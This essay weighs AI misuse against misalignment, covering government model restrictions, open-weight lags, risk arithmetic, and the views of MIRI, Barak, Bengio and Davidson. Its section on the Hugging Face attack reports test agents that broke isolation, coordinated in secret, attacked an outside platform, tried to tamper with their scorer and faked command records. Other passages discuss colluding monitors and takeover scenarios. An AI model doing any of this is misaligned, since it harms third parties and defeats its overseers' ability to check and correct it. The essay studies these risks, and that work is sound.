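In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

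Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their essay on government intervention when the executive order was still a rumour. They thought pre-release reviews were a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare. They were more worried about officials acting without the usual democratic process, and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models fits that description better than the voluntary framework does. Anthropic was already fighting the same administration over its designation as a supply chain risk. Even if the two matters were unrelated, other companies could see how much a quarrel with the government might harm them.

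Early access lets the government check for dangers, but it could also give officials, for up to 30 days, a flaw-finding model that foreign governments, journalists and domestic opponents lack. Outsiders would need to know who may use the model during that time and for what purpose. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration would not disclose details of the framework. There are good reasons to keep weapons tests secret, but they do not justify hiding the rules on how officials may use the models.

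Later that month Anthropic voluntarily restricted access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. This is close to the narrow restriction Barak recommends, because it addresses a specific weakness and has a condition for ending. But Anthropic decides when the filters are good enough, and it can keep using the new models itself. It plans to wait only 14 days before using each one for research on AI capabilities, so a long pause in public release would still widen the gap between its capabilities and everyone else's.

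Other developers kept releasing open weights. The French company Mistral released its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*), and Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65 per cent of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 per cent. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two other coding tests.

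These scores support Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that restrictions on the leading companies leave strong alternatives available, though they do not measure how much the models would help someone make a weapon. The scores also show that a gap remains, so restrictions can still delay access to the most dangerous abilities. The delay will end without warning if a developer releases an open model with those abilities before anyone has tested for them. The Commerce Department could make Anthropic switch off two hosted models in June, but no government can withdraw the copies of Large 4 and Ergo that people have already downloaded.

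## What changes when the tools arrive earlier

The risk from a tool depends on the exposure period, which is the time between a dangerous capability becoming available and adequate defences being in place. Arriving in 2030 instead of 2034 does not by itself make a tool more dangerous.

Bringing the tools forward changes the exposure period only if the defences move by a different amount. If faster work makes the tools arrive Δ years sooner and the defences δ years sooner, the exposure period, E, grows by Δ − δ years, or shrinks if δ is larger than Δ.

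### Time at risk and risky steps

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom separated state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and adds up for as long as the condition lasts. For example, a planet with no defence against asteroids has a small chance of disaster every year, so its risk over two centuries is about twice its risk over one. A step risk comes from a single transition and ends when the transition is over. Hurrying does not reduce a step risk in any simple way. In Bostrom's example, running through a minefield twice as fast does not halve the chance of treading on a mine.

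Misuse of tools is mostly a state risk, because someone could attempt an attack in any year before the defences are ready. The arrival of very capable agents is closer to a step risk, because much depends on whether the first ones have safe goals. But each new generation of agents could fail in a new way, which would make misalignment partly a state risk too.

In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, now often shortened to differential development. He wanted to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. Even people who cannot stop a technology forever may be able to influence what exists by the time it arrives. For example, they could build vaccine factories before anyone can easily design a virus. Building non-agentic AI before agents is a less clear example, because the same predictor could help design both the vaccine and the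 virus.

### A worked example

Let m be the probability of a misalignment catastrophe when capable agents arrive, and let h be the misuse hazard, roughly the chance per year of a misuse catastrophe while defences are missing. The chance of getting through E years without a misuse catastrophe is e^(−hE), and the chance of avoiding both kinds is (1 − m)e^(−hE). Therefore

total risk = 1 − (1 − m)e^(−hE)

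All the figures in this example are invented. Without the strategy, m is 10 per cent, dangerous tools arrive in 2034 and adequate defences arrive in 2037, so E is three years. The strategy brings the tools forward to 2030 and the defences to 2036, so Δ is four years, δ is one year and E grows to six years. m falls to 6 per cent because people have had time to use the tools to prepare for agents.

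| Misuse hazard per year | Total risk without the strategy | Total risk with the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| 1% | 12.7% | 11.5% |
| 2% | 15.2% | 16.6% |
| 4% | 20.2% | 26.1% |

The strategy helps when the hazard is low and does harm when it is high. The two risks are equal when

h × (Δ − δ) = ln[(1 − new m) / (1 − old m)]

The right-hand side is ln(0.94 / 0.90), or about 0.0435. With three extra years of exposure, the break-even hazard is about 1.45 per cent a year. At a hazard of 2 per cent, the same fall in m would justify only about 2.2 extra years.

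The break-even equation does not include the original exposure period, so expecting a long and dangerous wait for defences is not in itself a reason to oppose the strategy. The relevant question is how much longer the strategy would make that wait.

The timing of the defences can matter more than the timing of the tools. If the defences also came four years sooner, the strategy would cut total risk from 15.2 to 11.5 per cent at the 2 per cent hazard. Slowing agents down would give the same result if it reduced m by as much and didn't change when the tools and defences arrived.

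### If the tools soon become agents

The fall in m depends on a period in which people have capable tools but no equally capable agents. If someone connects the tools to agent software within weeks, nobody has time to prepare and m may stay at 10 per cent. In that case the exposure period still doubles, so total risk rises from 12.7 to 15.2 per cent at a hazard of 1 per cent, and from 15.2 to 20.2 per cent at a hazard of 2 per cent. The strategy then only adds risk, so it isn't worthwhile at any positive hazard.

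The strategy can be a mistake even if conversion is uncertain. Suppose m stays at 10 per cent if people convert the tools at once and falls to 6 per cent otherwise. At a misuse hazard of 1 per cent, the strategy breaks even when the chance of immediate conversion is about 31 per cent. On these figures, someone who thinks immediate conversion is likelier than that should reject the strategy, even though the misuse hazard is fairly low.

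### Where the simple model fails

Multiplying the two chances of survival is correct only if misuse and misalignment are independent. They may not be, since a government that is careless about guardrails would probably be careless about agents too. If the two dangers tend to occur together, total risk is lower than the formula gives, because some futures would be ruined by both.

The formula also treats both catastrophes as equally bad. Suppose instead that a misuse catastrophe is half as bad as a misalignment catastrophe, perhaps because more people survive and can rebuild, and that suffering both is as bad as suffering a misalignment catastrophe alone. At a hazard of 2 per cent, the strategy then reduces the expected loss from 12.6 to 11.3 per cent of the loss from a misalignment catastrophe, even though it makes some catastrophe more likely. People who agree on every probability can therefore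 disagree about the strategy because they differ on how bad each catastrophe would be.

Assuming a constant hazard probably understates the risk of long exposure periods. Suppose the hazard is 0.5 per cent in the first year and rises by half a point each year as the tools spread. Its average over three years is still 1 per cent, but its average over six is 1.75 per cent. The strategy then raises total risk from 12.7 to 15.4 per cent, although it looked beneficial when the hazard was a constant 1 per cent.

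The formula also treats the danger as over once defences arrive. This is reasonable for a virus that a vaccine can stop, but the danger that a president will use AI tools to escape the control of the courts may last as long as the tools do. With a hazard of 0.2 per cent a year, the chance of a permanent seizure of power by 2100 is 12.4 per cent if the tools arrive in 2034 and 13.1 per cent if they arrive in 2030. Halving the hazard from 2030 onwards would cut the chance to 6.8 per cent, so the quality of courts, elections and oversight would matter far more than whether the tools arrive four years earlier.

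But an early seizure of power could prevent the defences from ever arriving. A government with a working surveillance system in 2031 can use it against people who campaign for limits on surveillance in 2036. The date of the defences then depends on what happens during the exposure period, and even a short one could do permanent damage. This is a strong reason to pass laws on a tool's use before it arrives, when its future owners have less power to block them.

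### Whether defences can keep up

Faster research does not speed up everything equally. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, describes a world in which AI produces a century of technological progress in a decade. People would still think, learn and negotiate at about the same speed as now, and many institutions would keep their present timetables. The paper compares this to living through the last century's technological change while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

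According to the paper, progress should speed up most in subjects that depend on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. This could favour attackers in biology. Suppose a weapon takes three years of research and one year of production, while a vaccine takes one year of research and three years of trials, production and distribution. Both take four years. If a tool makes research ten times faster, the weapon takes 1.3 years and the vaccine 3.1, leaving people exposed for almost two years. These durations are invented, and the paper acknowledges that AI advisers might help governments approve and build things faster, which could shorten the gap.

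People can write and test a software repair quickly, but they still have to install it. Some people named October 2026 "Black October" because so many critical software flaws were disclosed that month. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. He cited a report that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain, but took this as a sign that the system was working, because more people were helping to fix the internet. He expected the rapid rise in known flaws to take a long time to level off. Finding a flaw before attackers do can eventually make software safer, but attackers can also learn from the announcement where to look in systems that nobody has updated.

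### How quickly the cost falls

The hazard is likely to rise during the exposure period partly because AI becomes cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for 0.04 cents a question.

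The cost of matching a given score falls fastest when a model first reaches it, at a rate of about 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge extra, until competitors catch up. Waiting even a year before releasing a dangerous capability would therefore delay a large fall in its price.

At the average rate of decline, 13-fold a year, AI work that cost $1 million when a tool first appeared would cost about $77,000 a year later and $450 after three years. A criminal who could not afford it at first could easily afford it three years later. How much this raises the risk depends on what else the crime requires. AI can do most of the work of reading a country's messages, so surveillance could become much cheaper. But the price of laboratory equipment and the time a novice needs to learn to grow cells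 do not fall 13-fold a year.

The test scores also leave out some of the cost of real projects. A reader of the article pointed out that people who use AI for open-ended work must pay for failed attempts, checking and human approval, and expected those costs to fall much more slowly. Another reader asked how much AI companies' losses explain the low prices. Roodman and Bye consider their figures reasonably representative but not exact. Lower prices also benefit defenders.

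### How quickly open models catch up

Anyone can remove the guardrails from an open-weight model, so the hazard may jump when one catches up with the best closed models, which people can use only through their developers. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far the leading open models lagged by finding when a publicly available closed model had first matched each of them on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

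Kimi was only 64 days behind when its developer, Moonshot, published the weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true lag could be longer.

By other estimates, defenders have a little more time. Mozilla put the lag at 4.4 months in September, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind in cyber skills, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, a newer Chinese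 model, on an index compiled by Epoch AI.

AISI's tests provide limited evidence that abilities useful in a tool spread sooner than those useful in an agent. On 70 fairly narrow tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it matched only a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it uses fewer tests. The results also don't show whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not keep following a long plan. The open models were also cheap to run. The simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far.

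Not everyone can run a model whose weights are public. Mozilla's suggested setup for Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, uses at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fits on one such chip scored 23 points below the top of the index Mozilla used. However, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, leading performance reaches a consumer graphics chip within a year. A well-funded criminal group could therefore have a capability within a few months of its public release, and a person with a good home computer could perhaps have it within a year.

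AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. This helps, but many defences need much longer. Suppose a guarded tool has a misuse hazard of 0.5 per cent a year, an open copy has one of 2 per cent, and defences take three years. With no lag, the hazard over those three years adds up to 6 per cent. With a lag of six months before the open copy appears, it adds up to 5.25 per cent, so the lag removes only an eighth of the hazard.

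Developers can practise differential development within a single model, extending the lag for one capability without withholding the whole model. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training while keeping its general coding skills. The model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's test of finding and exploiting flaws, while a similar version trained without these precautions scored 90.5 per cent. The precautions delay the danger more than they remove it, since the released model still beat its predecessor on the test and users can train it further.

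The lag between leading and following developers also doesn't stop followers from getting a tool earlier when the leaders do, because followers learn from leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) puts Chinese models six or seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if their developers could not learn from American work. One way they can learn is distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers. If an American company brought a tool forward by a year, its Chinese competitors would probably have their own version much sooner too. A company that finishes a tool early but keeps it private gives competitors less to copy and can use the time to build defences.

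### How far policy can move the dates

The worked example moves the tools by four years, but the measures companies have taken seem to move capabilities by days or weeks. When Amodei announced Anthropic's pause in new releases, he also said that the company had delayed pretraining (the first main stage of training a language model) for its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that in a simulation by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

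At a misuse hazard of 2 per cent a year, removing three days of exposure would lower the risk by less than 0.02 percentage points. Three days would also be too short to build a vaccine factory.

Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that Anthropic's own 14-day version would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are limited because researchers can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

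These estimates are for slowing general AI down, so they do not show how far extra money could bring non-agentic tools forward, but they do show how easily work can continue despite a single change. If a programme to speed up tools gained only a few weeks, it would add little misuse risk but also give people very little time to prepare for agents. A fall in m from 10 to 6 per cent would then be hard to believe.

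Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. ChinaTalk is more optimistic that the United States could slow down alone and stay ahead, because American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their competitors, who would also have less new work to learn from. If Lifland is right, speeding up tools cannot create enough time between their arrival and that of agents unless governments also slow the development of agents.

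### Tools that prepare people and tools that prepare agents

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) makes a broader case for changing the order of AI's effects, because early changes affect who has power, what people understand and what they can do about later changes. In one scenario, AI has only modest effects until a breakthrough quickly leads to superintelligent agents, and today's institutions face them almost unprepared. In another, AI first improves how people find information, make decisions and reach agreements, so when powerful agents arrive, governments understand their situation better and may be able to coordinate on a scale that is impossible now.

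Forethought considers the first path unusually dangerous and suggests avoiding it by speeding up other uses of AI, especially those that contribute little to progress towards superintelligence. It also argues that people today have a particular advantage in shaping the early changes. Later researchers will be more numerous and will have AI to help them with later problems, but they cannot go back and improve how the early changes went.

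This is a much narrower recommendation than speeding up non-agentic AI in general. Forethought lists wide access to dangerous knowledge as a possible early effect of AI, and warns that AI built into information platforms could mislead people instead of helping them. In terms of the worked example, the best tools to speed up are those that bring defences forward, or reduce m, without also bringing weapons forward. A program that helps diplomats check whether a treaty is working might qualify, but a general predictor that can also design proteins probably would not.

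Forethought argues that other technologies could change the world before AGI arrives, because existing systems already seem close to being able to cause major changes, technology rarely advances in one large jump, and people can adopt a good product quickly. It is more confident that the order in which technologies arrive matters than it is about which order is best.

*LLMs as a planning overhang* proposes speeding up agents instead of planning tools, a proposal that also depends on which arrives first. Safety researchers use "hardware overhang" for a stock of computers that a new AI program could exploit at once, and the essay argues that tools can build up a similar stock of planning and forecasting ability. An agent that can consult an excellent planning tool skips the early stage people might have hoped for, in which agents plan poorly and have no more influence than an ordinary person,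 so everyone has time to learn from their mistakes.

If that is right, the strategy could raise m instead of lowering it. Suppose m rises to 12 per cent because the first agents can consult such good tools. With a 1 per cent hazard and six years of exposure, total risk would be 17.1 per cent, compared with 12.7 per cent without the strategy. Forethought and the essay both hold that early tools make whoever comes next more capable, but they differ over whether people will use the tools to prepare before agents can use them too.

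Speeding up agents is a risky remedy. One reader of the essay replied that a developer who opens a path to dangerous AI cannot expect everyone else to stop when that developer does. Another preferred to ban goal-maximising agents and meet the demand for them with language models in carefully limited software. This reader noted that nobody has cloned a person, though geneticists would presumably enjoy doing so. The comparison gives some hope that societies can forbid a technology, but cloning a person would require a clinic, a willing mother and nine months, while someone who already has a capable predictor may need only a short program to make an agent.

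## How proponents and critics weigh misuse against misalignment

Someone who calls misuse a greater danger than misalignment may mean that it is more likely, that it would do more harm, that the harm would be harder to undo, or that people could do more to prevent it. They may also mean that work on alignment makes misuse worse. A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, an engineered virus might be more likely than an AI takeover but leave survivors who could rebuild.

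### Bengio's ranking

In April 2026 Bengio told Wiblin that a small group using AI to build a dictatorship that eventually becomes worldwide was probably more likely than loss of control. Wiblin's summary of the interview also ranks catastrophic misuse as more likely than loss of control. Bengio's ranking is based partly on his own research, which he now thinks offers a way to stop AI from acting on goals that nobody gave it. The ranking excludes cases in which someone deliberately sets an AI free.

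The ranking also depends on his method working and on developers using it. Suppose loss of control has a 20 per cent chance without the method and a 1 per cent chance with it, while misuse has a 10 per cent chance either way. If x is the chance that the method works and every leading developer adopts it, then

chance of loss of control = 20% − 19% × x

Misuse is a more likely catastrophe than loss of control only if x is above about 53 per cent. The chance of loss of control falls from 16.2 per cent when x is 20 per cent to 4.8 per cent when x is 80 per cent.

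There is little evidence yet about the true value of x. Bengio and colleagues published the mathematics in July, but nobody can check whether a real system meets its main conditions. LawZero had raised about $35 million by the time of the interview, whereas a model as large as the leading ones would cost billions. It plans to train small models with the new method and compare them with conventional models of the same size. It also plans to retrain existing open-weight models, which would be quicker but would lose the mathematical guarantees. Good results would make it more likely that the method works, but competitors could still ignore it. One reader of the interview thought Scientist AI would be more promising if a global ban on superintelligence came first, because developers could then settle on it as the safe approach.

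Bengio still takes seriously the danger he ranks lower. He says even a 1 per cent chance of everyone dying is unacceptable, and his most urgent request to companies is to stop using untrustworthy AI to design its successors. He also proposes a treaty whose members would develop advanced AI safely, promise not to use it to dominate other countries, and share its benefits.

### The case for putting misalignment first

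Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill everyone, no matter who built it. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. MIRI's 2025 statement *The Problem* puts the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments intervene aggressively.

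The argument starts from the claim that AI will surpass human ability. In Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

MIRI also argues that AI systems become more goal-directed as they become more capable. Long projects run into unforeseen obstacles, so a system that can finish one has to keep pursuing its target despite them. Stockfish, the leading chess program, changes its tactics when an opponent blocks them but keeps playing to win. A similar system in the real world would treat people who tried to switch it off or correct it as another obstacle.

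MIRI thinks developers cannot choose an AI's goals. Training selects for behaviour that scores well, and many different goals can produce that behaviour. Evolution selected people for reproducing, yet they ended up wanting sweet and fatty food, and they still wanted it after inventing junk food that harms them. MIRI expects AI to acquire similarly unpredictable goals. Nearly any of them would be easier to achieve with more resources and no rivals, so a superintelligence would have reason to remove humanity.

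By this reasoning, misuse of a superintelligence is almost impossible, because a dictator could not direct it either. MIRI writes that the builders of a superintelligence would not have it; "rather, the ASI has you". But this argument doesn't apply to weaker systems. AI already helps police and criminals, so plenty of misuse could happen before anyone builds a superintelligence.

The tools-first strategy requires that a very capable AI can exist without goals. MIRI defines goal-oriented behaviour as persistently changing the world to produce a particular outcome. A predictor that answers a question and stops does not do this, although a harness that keeps consulting it does. MIRI's argument that capability brings goals is therefore stronger against trusting agents than against building predictors.

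Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions they leave open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI. Readers of *The Problem* on LessWrong argued at length about the last question. One thought that three years with AI of roughly human ability would make a takeover about a third as likely, partly because people could use that AI for safety work.

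A defender of MIRI's position compared AI to a dragon. Its owners can learn from it while it is a harmless baby, but they have to apply those lessons correctly the first time to an adult that can burn down the city, even if it takes ten years to grow. A critic replied that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change of circumstances alone is not a reason to expect failure. The critic agreed that the danger is much greater if the AI is working against its makers, because it can then hide a problem until they can no longer fix it. Evidence that present AI systems coordinate and conceal their actions therefore matters a great deal to this dispute.

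### Barak on bounded misalignment and a "hot mess"

Barak saw little sign of such hidden plans when he published *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* in July 2026. He describes current misalignment as bounded, meaning that a model's failures are related to the task it was given. It may follow an instruction literally and miss the point, or pursue a goal so aggressively that it breaks rules the user took for granted. But it does not usually pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing something unrelated.

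Barak doesn't think this is because the models are too weak to plan. An OpenAI model had recently refuted the planar unit-distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim in geometry, and a summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages. Barak accepts that scheming may appear in more capable models, and he doesn't define bounded misalignment precisely or prove that it is the main kind.

If Barak is right, developers can use AI to monitor AI, because a monitor has no reason to collude with an agent that has a different task. If each monitor misses 20 per cent of violations and their errors are independent, three monitors together miss 0.8 per cent. Adding monitors does not help if they collude. Barak expects misalignment either to grow or to shrink as AI systems help to build their successors. He is optimistic that developers can make it shrink with enough investment, without new discoveries. He works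 for OpenAI, which sells agents, but writes in a personal capacity.

If AGI does turn out badly, Barak guesses that the cause will be a "hot mess", a combination of failures of which none would be enough alone. He compares this to the First World War, which no party intended to become a four-year global conflict. In his sketch of how it might happen:

1. People blame AI for job losses, and public opposition slows the building of data centres.
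2. Companies reserve scarce computing power for their richest customers, which increases inequality.
3. A terrorist group uses AI in a serious attack, though not a catastrophic one.
4. The US government panics and restricts new models to laboratories and national security.
5. China stops releasing open models and starts a secret programme of its own.
6. One side believes that it has a large but temporary lead, and strikes first.

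Misuse, misalignment and concentration of power can all contribute to the same disaster, so counting only the catastrophes each could cause alone understates the risk. In Barak's sketch, a restriction meant to prevent misuse also makes the race more dangerous. Rapid change also adds to the instability, which is a reason to be wary of speeding up tools even if no single tool would cause a catastrophe.

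### The attack on Hugging Face

The best recent evidence about misaligned agents comes from a July 2026 test in which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. In this benchmark, each agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model that was unusually persistent. Some tasks were accidentally impossible.

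The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they installed software from a shared store. On 8 July one of them used the store to leave a message asking for help. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents eventually used the store as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of these agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

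Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They held back because they believed the automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way, so they spent days looking for ways to alter the target software, the records or the scoring itself. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented the check they feared, so the flags alone would have been enough to pass.

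This was misalignment rather than misuse, because nobody asked the agents to attack anyone and they recognised that doing so was outside their tasks. It partly fits Barak's description, because the agents were still trying to pass the test. But it weakens his case for AI monitors, because agents with different tasks formed a common plan, and some risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR assessed, agents had faked some of the record of the commands they ran, though only on a small scale. The incident showed that giving agents different tasks may not stop them from working together against the people in charge. It did not directly test whether a monitor would collude, because these agents were taking a test and not monitoring one another.

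METR's investigation had serious limits. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigation did not cover the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

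Cotra, one of the investigators, gave a more alarming personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Six months earlier, the known cases of this kind mostly involved single agents cheating on their own tests. She felt that, in scale, cooperation and deception, the attack was more than halfway from those cases to a full AI takeover, though she was not giving a probability. She thinks that within six months, leading agents will probably be able to set up a hidden and lasting operation inside an AI company, which could recruit newer models and weaken the security systems meant to find it.

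A commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to finish their tasks and found communicating and hiding things useful. This is not very reassuring, because MIRI's argument also starts with a system that pursues an ordinary task too persistently.

The incident is also evidence about whether people will get a warning before a takeover. Barak expects warning signs, but in *Will there be warning shots?*, a web page accompanying their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI may never behave in an unmistakably alarming way while it is still too weak to be dangerous, because each escape attempt will seem only slightly worse than the last. The attack supports Barak's view because it was a fairly clear warning. But Cotra fears that it may be the last, because the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and could easily have hidden more from people.

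The attack strengthens the case for avoiding agents, since it required thousands of actions and messages over several days. A predictor that answers one question and keeps no memory could not have carried it out without a harness. But the attack doesn't show how likely people are to misuse a predictor.

### Whether a human takeover would be worse

The severity of each outcome could matter as much as its probability. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a person using AI to take over the world. He calls the essay a rough research note and has limited confidence in its conclusions.

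Davidson's main reason is that different pressures shaped people and AI. Selfishness and cruelty often helped people's ancestors, and people can still profit from them when nobody is watching. Developers, by contrast, reward models for seeming kind and honest, and can watch them far more closely than society watches anyone. A human ruler might also torture people out of sadism or revenge, whereas an AI with strange goals would have little reason to. He adds that an AI able to take over the world would probably be too competent to make disastrous mistakes, though a human ruler could avoid some of these by taking an AI's advice.

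The strongest consideration on the other side is that an AI that takes over would differ from the average AI. Suppose people's values average 0 on some moral scale, with a standard deviation of 1. AI systems' values average 1, with a standard deviation of 3 because nobody knows much about what values future systems will have. If only those scoring below −2 seize power, those people average −2.4 and those AI systems average −3.6. The AI takeover is then worse, even though the typical AI is better than the typical person.

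Davidson replies that whether someone seizes power depends less on their goals than on their willingness to cooperate and respect limits. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to teach the AI to accept correction, but they might still have taught it fairly good values. Suppose the people who seize power are at least two standard deviations below average in cooperativeness, and the AI systems that do so are at least one below. If cooperativeness has a correlation of only 0.3 with good values, the average score for good values is −0.7 for the people and −0.4 for the AI systems, so the human takeover is worse. The result depends on how closely good values and cooperativeness are correlated, which nobody has measured. Davidson also suspects that people willing to take over the world are unusually likely to be narcissistic or ruthless.

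Other points favour a human ruler. Most people value friendship, love and play, and someone who already controls everything has less reason to mistreat others. Davidson also warned that developers would increasingly train AI on automated tasks that reward steady progress and ignore kindness. An AI trained mostly this way might use the future for something almost worthless to people. Developers have since moved in that direction, so the good behaviour of early 2025 models is now weaker evidence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were often generous, but to one another rather than to people.

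Davidson thinks that people and AI naturally learn similar concepts, so an AI's goals would probably be recognisable and mostly good. MIRI would reject much of his optimism. It expects that most goals a superintelligence might have would leave no room for humans, and compares training an AI to teaching a tiger not to eat its keeper, which does not make the tiger care about the keeper's life. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people there had previously considered the question and concluded that a human takeover was probably better in expectation than an AI takeover.

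This comparison overstates the harm from misuse in a world with only tools, where a ruler would still need followers. If a tool-assisted dictatorship had a 2 per cent chance of ending each year, it would have about a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century. If agents cut the annual chance to 0.2 per cent, its chance of lasting a century would rise to about 82 per cent. Recovery from an AI takeover may be even less likely than recovery from such a dictatorship, because a capable AI would resist attempts to change its goals. But a tool could help someone release a virus that killed most of humanity, which the survivors could not undo.

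### What researchers have said in surveys

Surveys show that researchers disagree, but are little help in deciding who is right. For the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent questions to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, of whom 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide 100 per cent probability among five explanations and "other". Three involved misaligned AI taking control, and the remaining two were war and misuse.

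Each named explanation had a median of between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and "other" had a median of 20 per cent. The median respondent gave the three misalignment explanations 50 per cent in total. The way a survey divides the possibilities can affect the answers, so Clarke, Carlier and Schuett might have got a different total if they had offered one misalignment explanation and several kinds of misuse.

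Individual researchers disagreed much more than these medians suggest. Each explanation had at least one supporter who gave it 70 per cent or more, while 77 per cent of respondents gave at least one explanation 5 per cent or less. They were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Since entering the field, 69 per cent had lowered their estimate for the classic scenario of a single superintelligence seizing control. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett note that this may only mean that other disasters now seemed likely to happen first.

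The definitions in the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* make it hard to apply to tools. Its misuse category excluded harm in wars that would not have happened without AI, and it had no separate category for lasting dictatorship. Its definition of an AI catastrophe also appeared to include disasters that more AI could have prevented, and readers complained that this combined the danger of too much AI with that of too little. Respondents also estimated shares of blame assuming a catastrophe happened, rather than the chance of one. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it predates today's AI agents.

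AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed machine learning researchers about the overall danger from AI. It reports that the median respondent seemed to put the chance of extinction from human-level AI at 5 to 10 per cent, a figure that does not separate misuse from misalignment. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* points out that such surveys can suffer from response bias, because people who think the question is silly may not respond.

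Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). More than half thought that six scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern, including the spread of false information, authoritarian control of populations and worsening inequality. These answers show that worry about misuse extends well beyond AI safety specialists, but they don't measure how likely researchers think a catastrophe is. A researcher can be extremely concerned about false information without expecting it to end civilisation.

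### Ratings of war, totalitarianism and decay

In his report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Martin used the survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett as a starting point for studying catastrophes caused by human decisions. He deliberately left out AI takeovers, so his ratings compare kinds of misuse with one another but not with misalignment.

| Type of catastrophe | Plausibility | Severity | Example |
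|---|---|---|---|
| War | Moderate | High | AI speeds up weapons research and makes rivals think that everything is at stake |
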